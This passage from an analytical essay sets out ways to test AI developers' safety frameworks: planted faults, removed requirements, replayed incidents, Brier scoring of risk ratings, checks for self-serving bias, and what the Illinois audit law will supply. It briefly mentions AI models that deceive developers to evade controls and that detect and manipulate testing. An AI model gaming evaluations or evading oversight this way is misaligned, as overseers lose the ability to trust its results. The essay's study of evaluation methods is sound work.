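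METR was the only evaluator for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. If a second evaluator assessed the same four companies in the same months, outsiders could see how often two expert teams reach the same verdict, though the companies would have to give both teams access to their files.

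### Planted faults

When testers plant the faults themselves, they know what a correct assessment should find. They might switch off a filter on one route into a model, alter a test score, leave a test machine connected to the internet or put a false claim in a safety case. The people applying the rules know there may be planted faults, but not how many or where.

The figures in this table are invented.

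| | Short list | Long framework |
|---|---|---|
| Faults planted | 40 | 40 |
| Faults caught | 30 (75%) | 32 (80%) |
| Share its users expected to catch | 80% | 98% |
| False assurance | 5 points | 18 points |

In this trial, users of the long framework missed slightly fewer faults than users of the short list, eight rather than ten, but they were more misled about how many they would miss. They expected to miss about one, while users of the short list expected to miss eight. This matters if users rely on their expectations to decide whether to pay for monitoring after release. Suppose that monitoring would catch half of the missed faults. Users of the short list would pay for it because they expect to miss eight faults, and five of their ten missed faults would remain. Users of the long framework would see little need for it, so all eight of theirs would remain.

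Chance could easily explain the difference of 5 points in faults caught. If the two sets of faults are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{40}+\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{40}}\approx 0.18$$

The long framework could really be 23 points better than the short list, or 13 points worse. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, the number of faults needed for each set of rules is:

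$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.75\times 0.25+0.80\times 0.20)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}100$$

Testers can reduce this number by planting the same faults under both sets of rules, with separate teams. If both sets gave the same result on 34 of the 40 faults, a little under 500 would be enough.

A test needs far fewer faults to detect overconfidence. If the long framework really caught 98% of faults, its users would miss eight or more out of 40 only about once in a million trials. Forty faults are enough to show that these users expect too much, but not that they are more overconfident than users of the short list. The gaps between expected and actual catch rates differ by 13 points, which is also within the margin of 18. That comparison would need about 160 faults for each set of rules.

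Testers can plant only the faults they can think of, but the Nimrod's safety case failed because its writers had missed a danger. The faults should at least come from people who have read neither set of rules, because otherwise the long framework will score well on faults copied from its own headings. A simple count of the faults found also gives a trivial fault the same weight as a deadly one.

Anthropic accidentally ran a version of this test. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The fault lasted eleven months, but one case can't show what share of such faults the company catches.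 Testers could plant a similar fault by switching off a filter on a harmless test channel, without warning, and counting the days until somebody noticed.

### Removing a requirement

A requirement that never affects a decision may be useless. To check, testers could take twenty past release decisions, remove one requirement and its evidence from each file, and ask new teams to decide again. Other new teams would get the complete files, because teams sometimes disagree even with the same evidence. If the remaining rules let more harmless systems through than before, the testers would tighten them to keep the overall strictness the same.

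A requirement is useful if teams without it make more mistakes on systems with known faults than teams with it. If a company can remove half of its framework and its teams still reach the same decisions, that half may be what Rae and colleagues called safety clutter.

Several things could make a useful requirement look useless:

- Twenty decisions are few. Even if none of them changes, the requirement could still matter in up to about 14% of cases.
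- Two requirements may overlap, so that removing either one changes nothing and removing both does harm.
- Some requirements work before anyone makes a decision. Engineers who expect an inspector to read their logs may keep better logs, and the old files already include that benefit.

To measure the last effect, a company would have to drop the requirement for some randomly chosen future projects. It would have good reason not to try this with a dangerous model.

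Unplanned lapses can provide a little of the same evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each Risk Report to describe any case Anthropic considers noteworthy in which its safeguards departed from those in the previous report, and how the departure affected the level of risk.

### Replaying past incidents

Researchers can also ask whether a set of rules would have stopped past accidents. They would describe each incident or near miss as it looked the day before, and mix in descriptions of ordinary days when nothing went wrong. Readers who don't know the outcomes would then apply each set of rules and say whether the work should stop. The better set would stop work before more of the incidents while stopping it on the same number of ordinary days. This tests what the rules cover, but it can't show whether busy staff would have followed them.

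Rules should be tested on incidents that happen after they are written. A one-line rule requiring an outsider to confirm that a test is isolated before it starts would have covered the break-ins of 2026. But anyone who proposes it now already knows about those break-ins, so covering them doesn't show that the rule would cover new ones. This is overfitting again. Testing on past incidents also favours long frameworks, because they have room for a clause about each one. A fair test would fix both sets of rules today and apply them to the incidents of 2027.

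Anthropic's policy requires the company to review some of its past decisions. If it starts using a powerful model internally between two Risk Reports, it must state in the next report whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has since learned. This test is limited because the company is judging its own decisions and already knows how they turned out.

### Scoring risk ratings

Weather forecasters often grade their predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. A lower score is better. If someone always states a probability *p* for events that happen a share *q* of the time, the average score is:

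$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The first term measures how misleading the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the events are. In the invented example, the short list scores 0.0025 + 0.1875 = 0.190, and the long framework scores 0.0324 + 0.16 = 0.192. The totals are almost equal even though the long framework's users were much more overconfident. Testers should therefore report the two terms separately.

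With many ratings to score, the results would favour the long framework if systems it gave a 2% or 20% chance of failure failed at about those rates, while the short list rated them all the same. The results would favour the short list if the long framework's finer ratings were no more accurate. Neither result would show that the rules had made any system safer, since forecasts can be accurate even when safeguards are bad.

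Anthropic rated the same dangers in February and August 2026, using words rather than numbers. Its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that two of the four ratings got worse, although neither rose above "low". Nobody can score these ratings without knowing what frequency "low" stands for. A change may also mean that the models became more capable, not that the first rating was wrong.

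The second rating that changed, for known chemical and biological weapons, is more informative. According to rud.is, Anthropic revised it in hindsight after disclosing the gap in its filters. Anthropic had published the February report while the filters were still off for the affected traffic, so the original rating relied on a safeguard that was partly missing.

Developers could estimate the probabilities of smaller events that happen often enough to be counted. They might forecast whether an outside team will defeat a filter within 30 days, or whether an audit will find a safeguard switched off. With a few dozen such forecasts a year, outsiders could score the developers' accuracy.

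### Checking for a lean

Honest mistakes should push a risk estimate up about as often as down. Researchers can list the errors and doubtful choices in a company's reports and count how many favour the conclusion least burdensome for the company. By chance alone, at least nine out of ten would do so only about 1% of the time.

To compare two sets of rules, researchers need to vary what teams stand to lose by finding high risk. They could give every team the same evidence and tell a random half that a finding of high risk will delay a product and cost them a bonus. The better rules are those under which findings change least when money is at stake. Detailed rules might reduce that change by leaving less room for interpretation, or increase it by giving teams more estimates to adjust. The German banks provided a natural version of this test, because only some of them could save capital by reporting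 a lower risk for the same company. A laboratory bonus is tiny compared with those savings, so the experiment would probably understate the bias toward reporting low risk.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains some of the best published material for such a check. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR found these problems with the survey:

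- The most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50% within three months. Someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was zero would both have ticked it.
- Five people first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with people whose answers implied higher risk, and it reported that the five had misread the threshold or changed their minds.
- One of the five never directly gave the reassuring answer, but Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.
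- One table in the survey asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

All four problems make the model look less capable. But they come from one survey and may share a cause, such as a hurried author, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, although it had only summaries of those conversations. Reviewers who are looking for hidden danger are also more likely to notice errors that understate it.

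METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a field of research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A test that scored only the final rating would have marked the report as correct despite its weak argument.

If a company can block unfavourable external reviews, the published ones will look better than the full set. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this review, but it didn't use it and made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not veto them. Under Anthropic's current policy, reviewers who conduct a full external review may publish anything except confidential information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, can also request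 a review, but Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it hadn't done so when the August report appeared.

### What the audit laws will supply

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits will be annual and start in 2028. California and New York have similar AI safety laws, but neither requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

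Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can read unredacted documents but can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and say whether it "substantially complied" with the Act. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Act will supply a little data for each of the six tests.

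| Test | What the Illinois Act will supply |
|---|---|
| Several teams, one system | A rough comparison, if a developer changes auditors |
| Planted faults | Nothing by requirement, though auditors could plant some when they assess internal controls |
| Removed requirements | Material changes to each framework, with the developer's reasons |
| Replayed incidents | Anonymous, combined information about incidents, first due by January 2029 |
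| Scored ratings | Summaries of risk assessments, with no duty to state probabilities |
| Lean | Each material departure from the rules, with an explanation |

Only a handful of developers are large enough for the Act to cover, so there will be few audits each year. The auditors will also mostly check whether each developer followed its own framework, which Stelling and colleagues found hard to determine when commitments are vague. Anthropic's policy also includes a yearly outside review, but it checks procedures and "not substantive outcomes".

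The incident data will leave out most near misses. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the Act's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Based on the public facts, the break-ins of 2026 would probably not have counted. The individual reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so researchers won't have the details they need for a replay.

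California may make it easier to find assessors. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed two bills in September 2026. One sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. A state with such a register could pick two auditors at random for the same developer and let them plant faults, which would produce more useful data than a longer audit report.

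### When the outcome is too rare to count

The hardest objection to answer is that none of the six tests measures catastrophes, which the rules exist to prevent. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 a year, and the true figure is one in 20. Although the estimate is fifty times too low, there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe to reveal the error.

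Lower targets are even harder to check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case in which a risk becomes unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. By the same arithmetic as for flight hours, confirming from experience alone that a system is below that level would take about 30 million system-years without such an event. Buhl and colleagues also report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe they do, and that such evidence is hard to produce.

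Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as planted faults and near misses, but people can game these. Staff may learn to recognize planted faults, and a company can define "near miss" narrowly. AI models may also game the tests. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. Testers can make gaming harder by keeping the faults secret and inventing new ones each time, but secrecy also makes it harder for the public to check the testers.

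Comparing how often staff catch planted and real faults can show whether the planted ones are a fair test. If staff catch 95% of planted faults, but their own checks found only eight of the 20 real faults that came to light in the same year, the planted ones are probably too easy or too recognisable. The gap in Anthropic's filters is the kind of real fault to include in this comparison.

Researchers can estimate how many real faults nobody has found, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose, with invented figures, that one team finds 20 faults in a system and another, working independently, finds 15, including six that the first team also found. The second team found 30% of the first team's faults. If it also found 30% of all the faults, there are about 50. Together the teams found 29, so about 21 remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone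 to find, and those may include the worst ones.

Some substitutes are also much harder to game than others. If an outsider tries to reach the internet from a test machine, the company's easiest way to pass is to disconnect the machine, which is what the rule is for. Asking staff whether they think a model is dangerous is easier to game, because the company can get a better result by rewording the question.
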